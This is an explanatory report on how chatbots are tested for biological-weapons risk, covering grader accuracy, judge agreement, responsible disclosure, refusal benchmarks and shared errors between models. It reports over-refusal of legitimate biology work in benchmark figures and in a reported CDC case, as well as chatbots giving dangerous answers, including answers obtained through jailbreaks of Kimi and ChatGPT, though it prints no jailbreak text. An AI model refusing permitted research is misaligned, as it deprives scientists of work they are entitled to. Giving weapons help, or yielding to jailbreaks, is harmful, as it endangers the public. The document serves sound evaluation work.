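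The automated judge in Jin and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini, gave the 50 answers an average score of 60, while the three experts gave them an average of 42. The gap was smallest for the most harmful answers, so the judge mainly overrated mild ones. Its ranking of the answers was better than its scores but still rough. The correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect match. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. The judge also seemed to rate models from its own family as more harmful. It scored GPT models about 8 points higher than other automated judges did, but models from other families only 1 to 3 points higher. Weidener and colleagues avoided this problem in their main test by choosing three judges from companies whose models they were not testing.

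Zhu and colleagues found that a safety-trained model might refuse to grade the material, so they relied on a program that looks for quantities, equipment and ordered steps. OpenAI could avoid this problem by using a version of its grader from before the company added safeguards, which outsiders generally can't do.

Zhu and colleagues' program assigned the right level to 91% of 250 answers that people had also labelled. It sometimes mistook irrelevant scientific numbers for instructions and missed useful information that contained no numbers. It also had trouble with long answers that looked like procedures but left out a necessary part.

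Errors like these matter most for products that seldom give dangerous answers. Suppose a grader catches 91% of the detailed answers but also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. If a product gives detailed answers half the time, the measured rate is 48%, close to the true rate. If the true rate is 2%, the measured rate is 6.7%, and most of the flagged answers are harmless. A tester can fix this with little extra work by having a specialist read every flagged answer from the safest products, plus a sample of the rest.

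### Agreement between judges

Two judges can agree often just by chance. If each of them labels 90% of answers safe at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A common statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these two judges agreed on 91% of answers, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, which is only moderate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A 91% agreement rate between a demonstration's reviewers may therefore be less impressive than it sounds.

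The two people who labelled answers for Zhu and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.93, while the experts in Jin and colleagues' study reached 0.68 when judging overall harm. The difference isn't surprising, because counting the details in an answer is easier than deciding how dangerous they are.

It also helps to know what the judges disagreed about. In Weidener and colleagues' main test, the three automated judges each gave a different label to 257 of 12,684 responses. The researchers settled these ties by recording the most restrictive label, which in all but one case was some form of refusal or non-response. They concluded that the judges had disagreed about the type of refusal, not about whether the model refused. That doesn't quite follow, because one judge's vote for refusal was enough to decide a tie. But the ties were only 2% of responses, so they could hardly affect the overall refusal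 rate.

High agreement among judges doesn't show that they are right. Zhu and colleagues' annotators agreed closely on how much the models disclosed, but nobody had asked them whether the information was true.

### The New York Times transcripts

The New York Times report of April 2026 relied on human specialists at every stage. The transcripts came from scientists AI companies had enlisted to look for catastrophic risks in their products. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT geneticist behind the 2023 classroom exercise, supplied several of the conversations the article describes. He has warned about the dangers of synthetic biology for years and has consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Another conversation came from a scientist in the Midwest who asked for anonymity for fear of professional reprisal.

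These scientists chose which transcripts to share, and that could bias the sample in either direction. People pick conversations that alarmed them, so the transcripts are probably worse than a typical exchange. But Esvelt considered some of his too dangerous to share, so the worst may be missing.

Having seven specialists review the transcripts was better than taking the scientists' word for it. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn told The New York Times that experienced people struggle less with making a virus than with turning it into a weapon, so he thought some of the chats could help them. Gustavo Palacios's doubts were about amateurs, so they don't contradict either view.

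A security specialist quoted in LBC News' *Grok instructs users how to make chemical weapons* did not share those doubts. The specialist argued that the chatbot's answers made laboratory work easier to understand, widened the pool of potential users and made them less likely to be caught. This case involved chemical weapons, for which the practical obstacles are different. Neither specialist based their comments on watching a beginner attempt the work.

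The New York Times gives no scores and doesn't report how many of the seven reviewers considered the transcripts dangerous, or whether they reached their views independently. The clearest judgment of accuracy it reports, about the 8,000-word virus protocol, came from the scientist who had requested the protocol. A table with seven anonymous scores for each transcript would have given readers much more information without revealing anything hazardous.

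OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all replied that the chats lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. In the article, none of them denied that its chatbot gave the answers, so the dispute is about whether the answers were complete and specific enough to be useful. The sharpest disagreement was over a recipe from Claude for a toxin that affects rodents, which Esvelt said a biologist could adapt to people relatively easily. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, replied that there is an "enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what someone would need to act. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the calculation ChatGPT had first declined and then performed did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm".

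Google's biologists judged Esvelt's Gemini chats harmless, but the company also said its newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" questions, including the request for the virus protocol. The two statements may be about different conversations, but the second suggests Google thought at least some of the answers were worth blocking.

Each side has an interest in the dispute. The companies sell the products, and Esvelt has long argued for tighter control of biological information. The reviewers' comments suggest that the transcripts had substance, but they don't establish that the answers would have worked. Readers can't judge that for themselves without the text, which The New York Times had good reason not to print.

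### Publishing without giving instructions

The more accurate and complete a chatbot's answer is, the better it demonstrates the danger and the stronger the case for keeping it private. A tester can safely publish a useless answer, but it proves little. But if the tester withholds everything, readers have to trust the tester's judgment of the answer, which may be wrong, and the company can deny the danger with little risk of being contradicted.

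Redaction is the usual compromise. The New York Times left the pathogen's name and other specifics out of David Relman's account. Zhu and colleagues set rules based on how detailed an answer is. They can generally share refusals and general answers after screening, may redact detailed answers, and withhold complete workflows from open release. They can release the labels for all answers separately, so outsiders can recheck the statistics. A redacted transcript is still good evidence that the chatbot answered, but it is poor evidence that the answer was right, because redaction removes the details on which accuracy depends.

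Some testers publish even less. The *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) study of AI agents for biology withholds its exact prompts and describes the outputs only in general terms. Readers can see how its four-level harm scale works, but they can't apply it themselves without the actual outputs.

Testers can check whether the answers are accurate by showing the full text to a few specialists in confidence, as The New York Times did. The nonprofit CivAI also had an expert check its demonstration. This works best when the tester does not choose all the reviewers. A company could nominate one or two, and all the reviewers could score the same transcripts before seeing each other's scores.

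Researchers with larger collections often restrict access instead. Zhu and colleagues require applicants to explain their purpose, their affiliation and how they will handle the data, and may give them only the part they need. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) offer the 542 biology prompts in *BioTIER* to AI developers for testing before release and post the refusal results in a public tracker. Fifteen specialists wrote the prompts, and each prompt needed consensus approval after three rounds of review. A drawback of restricting access is that critics need permission from the researchers they want to criticize. Developers who have the prompts could also train a model to refuse them without making it much safer on others.

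Weidener and colleagues withheld the text of their 15 most dangerous prompts but published a hash of each one. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a text, and changing even one character produces a different code. Anyone who later receives the prompts through approved channels can use the hashes to confirm that nobody has altered them. Journalists could easily do the same with transcripts, which would help when a company says it can't verify a finding. A matching hash would show that nobody had edited the transcript since the hash was published, but not that a chatbot wrote it.

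Withholding product names, as GAO did when it reported on Platforms A to D, keeps would-be attackers from learning which one to try. But it also keeps customers from knowing which products to avoid and spares the company public pressure to fix a weak one. There is much less reason to hide the name if the company has already fixed the weakness.

### Telling the company first

In software security, researchers commonly tell a company about a flaw and give it a fixed period, often 90 days, before they publish. This gives the company a chance to fix the flaw before attackers learn of it, provided someone there reads the message. NBC News contacted OpenAI and withheld its jailbreak because it still worked on some models.

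In July 2026, the security firm Mindgard got two models in the Kimi family, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, to give advice on biological weapons, according to bdnews24.com's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), which summarizes a BBC report from that September. Mindgard emailed Moonshot on July 27, wrote again a week later, and published a blog post on September 12, 47 days after the first message. Mindgard said Moonshot contacted it only after the BBC asked the company for comment.

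Moonshot then told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny and was talking to Mindgard, and it began an internal review. It also told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests. That may well be true, but it doesn't refute Mindgard's finding, because Mindgard used a jailbreak.

Kimi is also an open-weight model, so Moonshot can fix its own service but not the copies that people have already downloaded. Delaying publication until the service is fixed therefore protects fewer people, which strengthens the argument for never publishing the jailbreak.

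After a company announces a fix, the tester should repeat the original questions, along with reworded versions and some harmless questions. The company may have blocked only the original wording, or blocked so much that students can't get help with their coursework. The tester should also check any older versions of the chatbot that users can still choose, as they could with Claude.

Fixes also do not always last. Nearly three years after Esvelt's 2023 demonstration for the White House, The New York Times used a standard jailbreak to get ChatGPT to discuss details of the same virus. Google says its newest models refuse the more serious questions. The newspaper does not describe retesting them to check this, but it mentions a separate report that found Google's latest model worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biological prompts.

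## Comparing how often products refuse

A few transcripts aren't enough to show that one company's chatbot refuses less often than its rivals'. In 2026, three groups of researchers published biology benchmarks that test many models several times on the same questions, some of them harmless: BioTIER, RefusalBench and BioSecBench-Refusal.

### The same questions for 52 models

Marshall and colleagues, most of whom work at SecureBio, sorted the 542 prompts in BioTIER into three risk groups. SecureBio's plain-language summary, *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, explains who should get answers to the prompts in each group.

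| Group | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe | 249 | Nobody |
| Dual-use research | 149 | Verified researchers only |
| Related biology | 144 | Everyone |

The related-biology group contains ordinary science, plus general questions that sound risky but have harmless answers, on subjects such as biosafety and bioweapons. A model should refuse the other 398 prompts when they come from an ordinary user.

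The researchers tested 52 models from ten developers. They asked each question ten times, without jailbreaks, web search or follow-up questions, which gave them nearly 4,000 replies per model to the dangerous prompts alone. Three small AI models then voted on whether each reply contained what the user had asked for. A reply that opened with a warning but then gave the information counted as an answer. The scores measure compliance, not whether the answers were correct.

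Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous prompts and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. The best open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1%. Models from the same company also differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, refused only 28.1%. GPT-5 refused 73.4% and GPT-5 mini 46.9%. NBC News also found that GPT-5 refused more often than GPT-5 mini when it tested them with a jailbreak.

A small test can easily mislead when a model's refusal rate is in the middle of the range. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the dangerous prompts in May 2026. A journalist who picked three of them at random and asked each once would get three answers about 16% of the time and three refusals about 9% of the time. So about one such test in four would make it look as if the model always answered or always refused.

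The choice of topic can mislead even more. Every model refused the same ten dangerous prompts in at least seven of ten attempts, so a tester who used only those would conclude that all chatbots refuse. On another topic, which Marshall and colleagues do not name for safety reasons, most of the models answered every prompt, and even the four strictest answered up to 83% of them. A tester who chose that topic might conclude that chatbots have no safeguards.

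A user who tries several products can also get more answers than any single refusal rate suggests. The gain was small here because the most permissive model, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts by itself. Adding five more models raised the total only to 388.

### How much of the difference comes from filters

Weidener and colleagues wrote matched prompts for RefusalBench. The benign version concerned a human protein, and the riskiest concerned a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen.

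Anthropic's four models refused 44% of the benign prompts and all of the riskiest ones, while the other companies' models averaged 13% and 25%. Weidener and colleagues attribute this gap to Anthropic's access path, and two other results support this explanation. When they tried other opening instructions on a smaller set of prompts, refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models they tested, but by 27 to 87 points for three models from other companies. A separate filter would explain that stability, because instructions to the model wouldn't affect the filter. The researchers also wrote 15 openly harmful prompts that any model should refuse, and every Anthropic refusal of those was marked as filtered content.

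In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave research tasks to AI agents, which are models that can open files and run software, and recorded whether each refusal came from the company's filter or the model itself. Filters accounted for most refusals in most setups. With GPT-5.5, filters blocked 40% of the tasks based on published research, and the model declined another 4%.

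Model rankings therefore partly reflect the filters in front of the models. This matters to anyone choosing between products, because a company can tighten or loosen a filter without retraining the model or changing its name.

### Refusing the right questions

To combine the refusal rates for dangerous and benign prompts in one number, Weidener and colleagues use a measure called Youden's J, which subtracts one from the other:

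J = share of dangerous prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

Suppose one product refuses 95% of dangerous prompts and 60% of benign ones. Its J is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. Another refuses 80% of the dangerous prompts but only 5% of the benign ones, so its J is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. The second product refuses less but is much better at telling the two apart. A perfect product would score 1. A product would score 0 if it refused everything, refused nothing or decided by tossing a coin. A negative score means a product refuses benign prompts more often than dangerous ones.

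These are some of the RefusalBench results:

| Model | Riskiest prompts refused | Benign prompts refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 81.7% | 3.0% | 0.787 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 32.9% | 0.671 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 76.6% | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17.0% | 3.8% | 0.132 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.3% | 91.5% | 0.038 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.004 |

Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model in the test, yet it was almost as bad at telling dangerous prompts from benign ones as Llama, which refused almost nothing. Once a model refuses nearly all the dangerous prompts, making it stricter can only add refusals of benign ones. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, already refused all the riskiest prompts, so J fell by about two thirds when version 4.7 became stricter.

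However, even the riskiest prompts in the matched sets present the work as legitimate research, so refusing them isn't always right. Weidener and colleagues also calculated J with the 15 openly harmful prompts in place of the riskiest matched ones. Gemini's J rose from 0.132 to 0.922 because it refused 96% of the openly harmful prompts. Kimi's rose only to 0.085 because it refused nearly all the benign ones too.

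Models that refuse often can still distinguish dangerous prompts from harmless ones reasonably well. Marshall and colleagues don't report J, but based on their figures it is 0.73 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that refused most in BioTIER. Claude Opus 4.8 refused slightly fewer dangerous prompts and fewer harmless ones, and its J is above 0.8.

J also gives the two kinds of mistake equal weight, though few people would agree that turning away a student is as serious as helping a poisoner. Nor does it account for how common each kind of question is. Suppose each of the two imaginary products receives a million questions, of which 100 are dangerous. The stricter product would answer five of the dangerous questions and the other would answer 20. But the stricter one would also refuse about 550,000 more harmless questions, or roughly 37,000 for each dangerous answer it prevented. That might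 be justified if a dangerous answer could help start a pandemic, but not if the same information were already easy to find in libraries.

### Hazards that the wording doesn't reveal

BioTIER and RefusalBench mostly test whether a product detects danger in the text of a question. Wintermute and colleagues instead tested whether agents detect danger hidden in the data. They wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that looked like ordinary research but concealed a hazard, often in an attached file. They ran 16 combinations of model and agent software three times on each task.

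Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often. The routine tasks tended to contain words such as "pathogen", while the authors had kept obvious warning words out of the concealed hazards. Combinations that refused more of one kind also tended to refuse more of the other (correlation 0.91). This pattern is what one would expect if the filters were reacting to vocabulary, but it doesn't prove that they were.

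The researchers also asked the agents to judge whether each task was safe to accept instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok caught between 14.5% and 19.6% of the concealed hazards this way, compared with 13% when asked to carry out the tasks. The gain is small, and filters blocked so many requests that the agents judged few of them.

These results are not a fair basis for calculating J, which would be below zero for nearly every product. The authors designed the hazards to be hard to spot, so a model may miss one because it lacks the skill, not because its safeguards are lax. They also say that the routine tasks are not "perfectly safe", and that a company could reasonably choose to refuse some of them. The results are better evidence that filters miss hidden hazards than that companies have set their limits in the wrong place.

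### What over-refusal costs

In BioTIER, most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The main exceptions were Anthropic's strictest models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, and most of its mistakes were on borderline questions. How much over-refusal matters depends on who is asking, and a student with a biology question would seldom have trouble with most of these products.

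A protein designer would get far more refusals than BioTIER's results suggest. GPT-5.5 refused no more than about 2% of BioTIER's harmless prompts but 57.9% of RefusalBench's benign design tasks. Refusal rates also varied widely with the kind of work, even when the target was harmless. Anthropic's models refused 10% of requests to predict the structure of a human protein and 84% of requests to design an enzyme using one.

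Scientists increasingly use AI agents for jobs with many steps, and a refusal at any step can stop the job. If a model refuses 5% of harmless steps at random, it will finish a ten-step job only about 60% of the time. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a summary by LatchBio, one of the companies behind BioSecBench-Refusal, quotes the bioengineer Patrick Boyle, a co-author of the benchmark, on using leading models in May 2026: "my daily experience is one of frustration." Boyle has an interest in looser limits because his company works on AI for biology, but the refusal rates suggest that his complaint is genuine.

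Over-refusal may also have hindered public-health work. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, says that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak. The outbreak is well documented. Stobbe (2026), in *As hantavirus outbreak unfolds, the CDC is missing in action, experts say*, covered one aboard a cruise ship that May. There is much less evidence for the blocking, and The Next Web does not say how many researchers it affected, which version of Claude they were using or whether it delayed their work. How serious the problem was would also depend on whether the staff could switch to another tool.

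Companies sometimes refuse harmless questions deliberately. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. It had found in its assessments that the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. It said the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it built a more precise filter.

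In August 2026 Anthropic replaced the filter and reported that the new one blocked about 85% fewer biology requests. People could again get help with things like lab results and coursework. Fable 5 still does not handle virology, toxicology or molecular design for general users, so professional biologists lose the most. Anthropic promises them separate access.

When the filter blocks a question to Fable 5, the product automatically passes it to a weaker model, Opus 5, which may answer it. A tester who recorded only whether an answer appeared would miss the switch and might attribute Opus 5's answer to Fable 5.

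### Results depend on the questions and the date

The same model can have very different refusal rates on different benchmarks. Kimi K2.6 refused 95.3% of the riskiest prompts in RefusalBench but less than 30% of the dangerous ones in BioTIER. It also refused 91.5% of the benign prompts in RefusalBench but answered about 98% or more of those in BioTIER. These gaps could come from differences in the tasks, in how each team accessed the model, or in how they treated blank replies. Until the cause is known, neither set of results is a safe basis for judging how cautious Kimi is in general.

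A model's rank also depends on which other models it is compared with. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives Beam a refusal rate of 64.6% on BioTIER's dangerous prompts, second among 13 models. At least 16 of the 52 models that Marshall and colleagues tested had refused at a higher rate.

Results can change within weeks, even when the questions and models stay the same. Marshall and colleagues first tested these four leading models in May 2026 and repeated the test on July 2 with identical prompts and grading.

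| Model | Dangerous prompts refused, May | Dangerous prompts refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Gemini became much stricter on dangerous questions between May and July, going from the lowest refusal rate of the four models to the second highest. None of its refusals in May came from a filter outside the model, but nearly all of them did in July, so Google had probably switched one on. The share of the test's harmless prompts that each model answered changed by no more than about two percentage points.

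In May, Grok refused dangerous biology questions more often than Gemini did, but by July Gemini refused them more often. The claim that all leading chatbots behave alike was therefore wrong in both months, and making it about today's products would need support from a recent, dated comparison.

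## What it means when several products give the same answer

When several chatbots give the same answer, the conclusions a reader can draw depend on what the answers had in common and why. Although refusal rates vary widely, reports of demonstrations often name several chatbots together, and readers may treat the agreement as a finding in itself. If ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all gave the information, readers may infer that it must be correct and already public, and that no single company can stop it spreading or is to blame.

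### Four kinds of sameness

Suppose someone asks two chatbots how to remove limescale from a kettle. Their replies could match in any of these ways:

| Kind of sameness | What the replies would look like |
|---|---|
| Identical wording | Both contain the sentence "Let the vinegar work its magic while you put your feet up" |
| The same steps in different words | Both describe filling the kettle with diluted vinegar, boiling it, waiting and rinsing twice |
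| The same conclusion | One recommends vinegar and the other citric acid, but both conclude that a mild acid works |
| The same decision to answer | Both answer, but one gives a good method and the other a useless one |

When replies share a long passage of identical wording, they almost always share a source. Matching steps are weaker evidence of this, because the task itself dictates much of their order. If a test shows only that two products both answered, their answers may have nothing in common.

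No public demonstration involving chemical or biological weapons appears to have compared several products' answers. The reports show that several products answered, but not that their answers matched. The New York Times described conversations in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answered different questions. TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* describes an app built by CivAI that got apparent weapons instructions from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CivAI said outside experts had found the steps "by and large correct", but the article doesn't compare the two models' answers.

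Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, discussed a single test case with Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and concluded that all three gave accurate instructions. This supports the claim that the models all answered, and to a similar standard, but it doesn't show that they gave the same steps.

Benchmarks such as BioTIER put identical questions to dozens of models, but BioTIER's graders recorded only whether each reply contained what the user had asked for. Weidener and colleagues also compared models' decisions to answer. They recorded whether each model refused each of 141 prompts, then calculated how closely the models' results matched.

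Comparing the content would take more work but no new technology. A tester could put the same question to each product in a new conversation on the same day, then have a specialist break the replies into steps without knowing which product wrote them. The tester would also need a baseline, such as two replies from the same product and two written by human experts. Shared unusual mistakes would be the most revealing. Mapmakers have sometimes added invented streets to their maps to detect copying, since a rival whose map shows the same street has probably copied it.

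### An early comparison

Journalists were already drawing conclusions from similar answers in 2024. For *We Tested AI Censorship*, written for the technology site Gizmodo, Zeff and Germain asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and Meta AI 20 controversial questions. Gemini refused ten and Grok refused none. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI refused the same three: how to hotwire a car, how to extract the drug DMT, and which pornography sites are most popular in the United States.

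This was no coincidence. If three chatbots each picked three questions out of 20 at random, they would all pick the same three about once in 1.3 million tries. But these were among the most obvious questions for a cautious company to block, so three companies could easily have chosen them without looking at one another's products.

ChatGPT and Grok also answered a question about China's treatment of the Uyghurs in nearly the same words. Zeff and Germain suggested that companies were copying each other's answers to avoid attention. The similarity points to a shared source, but that could have been text both models learned from, or ChatGPT output in Grok's training data. The journalists had also asked for answers of a paragraph or less, which left less room for variety. They described their test as inconclusive, and it can't distinguish deliberate copying from these other explanations.

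### Why products agree

Products may give the same answer because it is right. Any competent chatbot will say that water boils at 100°C at sea level, and this doesn't suggest that one has copied another. Answers are correlated when they agree more often than answers from independent sources would, because the products share data, methods or sources.

Several products can give the same answer because their training data overlap. Developers collect much of their text from the public internet, so if many websites repeat a mistake, several models can learn it separately. Outsiders can rarely check how much two training collections overlap, because most companies don't publish them.

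Chatbots that search the web may give the same answer because they found and summarized the same page. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) tested 34 models on 169 radiology questions, with and without looking up material first. Looking things up increased agreement on 106 questions and reduced it on 30. Where agreement rose, the majority was right on 95 questions and wrong on 11, so shared sources mostly helped but sometimes led models to agree on a wrong answer. A tester can investigate whether shared pages explain the agreement by repeating the question with web search switched off.

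Developers sometimes train a new model on text from an older one, which may belong to another company. They can also do this by accident, because the web now contains a lot of chatbot text. Either way, the new model can pick up the older one's mistakes and recurring phrases.

Products can give the same answer because companies tuned them in similar ways. After the initial training, companies adjust a model toward answers that reviewers prefer. If reviewers at several companies like numbered steps and a warning at the top, the products will converge on that style. Models trained to refuse similar examples may also have similar gaps in what they refuse.

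**One model behind several brands.** A company can put its own name on a model it licenses from another company. The MIT exercise in 2023 counted Bing and GPT-4 as separate chatbots, although Microsoft had announced that March that Bing ran on GPT-4. Matching answers from the two would therefore have been only partly independent evidence.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right, so researchers learn more from the questions that both get wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two large public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions.

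| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, when both were wrong | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The comparison with random answers makes the models look more alike than they are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose 70% of people who get a question wrong choose the same tempting option, and the rest divide evenly between the other two wrong options. Two of these people, answering independently, would give the same wrong answer 54% of the time. Some of the shared "mistakes" may also be correct answers that the answer key marks as wrong.

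Some pairs of models agreed more than others, which tempting options don't easily explain. When both models were wrong, pairs on Hugging Face agreed about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and about 8 points more often if they were built on the same architecture, after allowing for other factors. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across companies. This matters for demonstrations because the best-known chatbots tend to be among the most accurate.

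Kim and colleagues also found an extreme case in which a Google model and one sold by the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. One may well have been based on the other, but the results alone don't prove it.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer for each of the 1,000 items. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. Nine independent models with the same error rates should have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected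 if their errors were independent. Differences in difficulty between items explained only a small part of the shortfall.

Models can also agree more with each other than with people. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified 100 examples of students' difficulties in math tutoring sessions. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.76 to 0.78 between pairs of models but only 0.52 to 0.60 between the models and the human consensus. Someone who looked only at the agreement between models would have thought the classifications more reliable than they were.

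Choosing models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims. In one version of the test, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and in another version it rose slightly.

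The reason is that two models can both be wrong by coincidence. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that each accepts, and *r* the correlation between their errors. Then:

share of false claims both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

If two models each accept 30% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, both will accept the same 9% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, that share rises to about 22%. Lowering the correlation to 0.4 reduces it to 17%, but lowering each model's error rate to 20% and leaving the correlation at 0.6 reduces it to 14%. In this example, making the models more accurate helps more than making them more varied.

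There is also evidence that models' knowledge differs in useful ways. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all the models failed on the same 5.2% of questions in a mathematics benchmark, but that at least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 graduate-level science questions. These differences are useful to someone who has many models and can recognize the right answer, but a journalist comparing three or four chatbots has only a few models and no way to tell which answer is right.

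### Similar writing

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' responses are when there is no single right answer, which multiple-choice tests can't do. They collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, and used software to score how close the responses were in meaning. Responses from different models to the same request had average similarities of 71% to 82%, while responses to unrelated requests scored 10% to 20%. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both described a phone case with the words "Elevate your iPhone with our".

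Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request will naturally be more alike than answers to different requests. They reanalyzed the original study's responses and picked out pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. Even these pairs typically scored 70% to 72% for similarity, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 80%, a level treated in the original study as a sign of repetition.

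A smaller effect remained, with ordinary pairs of responses passing the 80% mark two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. But neither team had a matched set of human answers, so nobody knows whether people's answers would have varied more. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own test, about 80% of the models' metaphors for time involved a river, a comparison people have made since antiquity.

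A similarity score for two weapons answers would have the same problem. Both answers would use the question's vocabulary and probably a numbered list, and both might follow the order that the task requires. A high score would therefore be weak evidence of a shared source unless the tester also compared the products' answers with answers by human writers or with separately written protocols.

### Does agreement show that an answer is correct?

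Suppose someone wants to know whether the old bridge in their town opened before 1900. They have no idea, so they start at 50%. They ask four chatbots. Each has an 80% chance of saying yes if the bridge opened before 1900 and a 30% chance if it didn't.

One yes raises the probability to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or 73%. If all four say yes and their answers are independent, it rises much further:

0.8⁴ / (0.8⁴ + 0.3⁴) = 98%

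But all four may have taken the date from the same local-history page. If so, the last three answers add no evidence, and the probability stays at 73%.

Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Statisticians have a simple formula for how many independent sources a group of *n* correlated sources is worth:

effective number of sources = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the average correlation between the products' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. Four products with a correlation of 0.6 count as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.6), or about 1.4 sources. At that correlation, even a thousand products would count as fewer than 1.7. Kohli used the same formula to find that the nine models, with an average correlation of 0.39, were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

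The table shows the results for the bridge example at different correlations, on the assumption that the four chatbots share one source in some cases and answer independently in the rest.

| Correlation | Effective number of sources | Probability after four yeses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 98% |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 88% |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 82% |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 78% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 removes much of the benefit of asking four products. It raises the user's chance of being misled by four yeses from 2%, the figure for independent answers, to 12%.

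Agreement between products is still some evidence that an answer is right. In Kohli's test, unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72.0% for all majority votes, though independent models would have been right almost every time when unanimous. Getting the same answer repeatedly from one product is weaker evidence. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 answers that students had collected from three GPT-4.1 models, with 50 attempts at each question. On a graduate-level science test, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions. Its usual answer was wrong on 48% of those questions.

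Disagreement is often easier to interpret. If one chatbot dates the bridge to 1887 and another to 1911, at least one of them is wrong. A tester can also look for contradictions within a product by asking about a claim and its opposite in separate conversations. Gorbett and colleagues used such pairs, including the statements that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two products accept both statements, the tester can tell that they share an error without knowing the right answer. This method misses cases where both products consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

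When chatbots describe a hazardous procedure, agreement between them could make incomplete instructions look complete. The chatbots in the MIT exercise left out an important technical requirement for one virus. If several products had learned from the same incomplete description, they might all leave out the same thing. A tester who only compared their answers would miss the omission, so an expert still has to check them.

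### Does it show that the information is public?

Rival companies don't normally share private data, so when their products give the same unusual detail, it's reasonable to guess that it came from a public source. If the wording is identical, the tester can easily check this by searching for the phrase, and checking is even easier if a product cites the page it used.

But the products may also give the same answer because one model learned the detail from another's output, or because several companies licensed the same books or journals, which ordinary readers would have to pay for.

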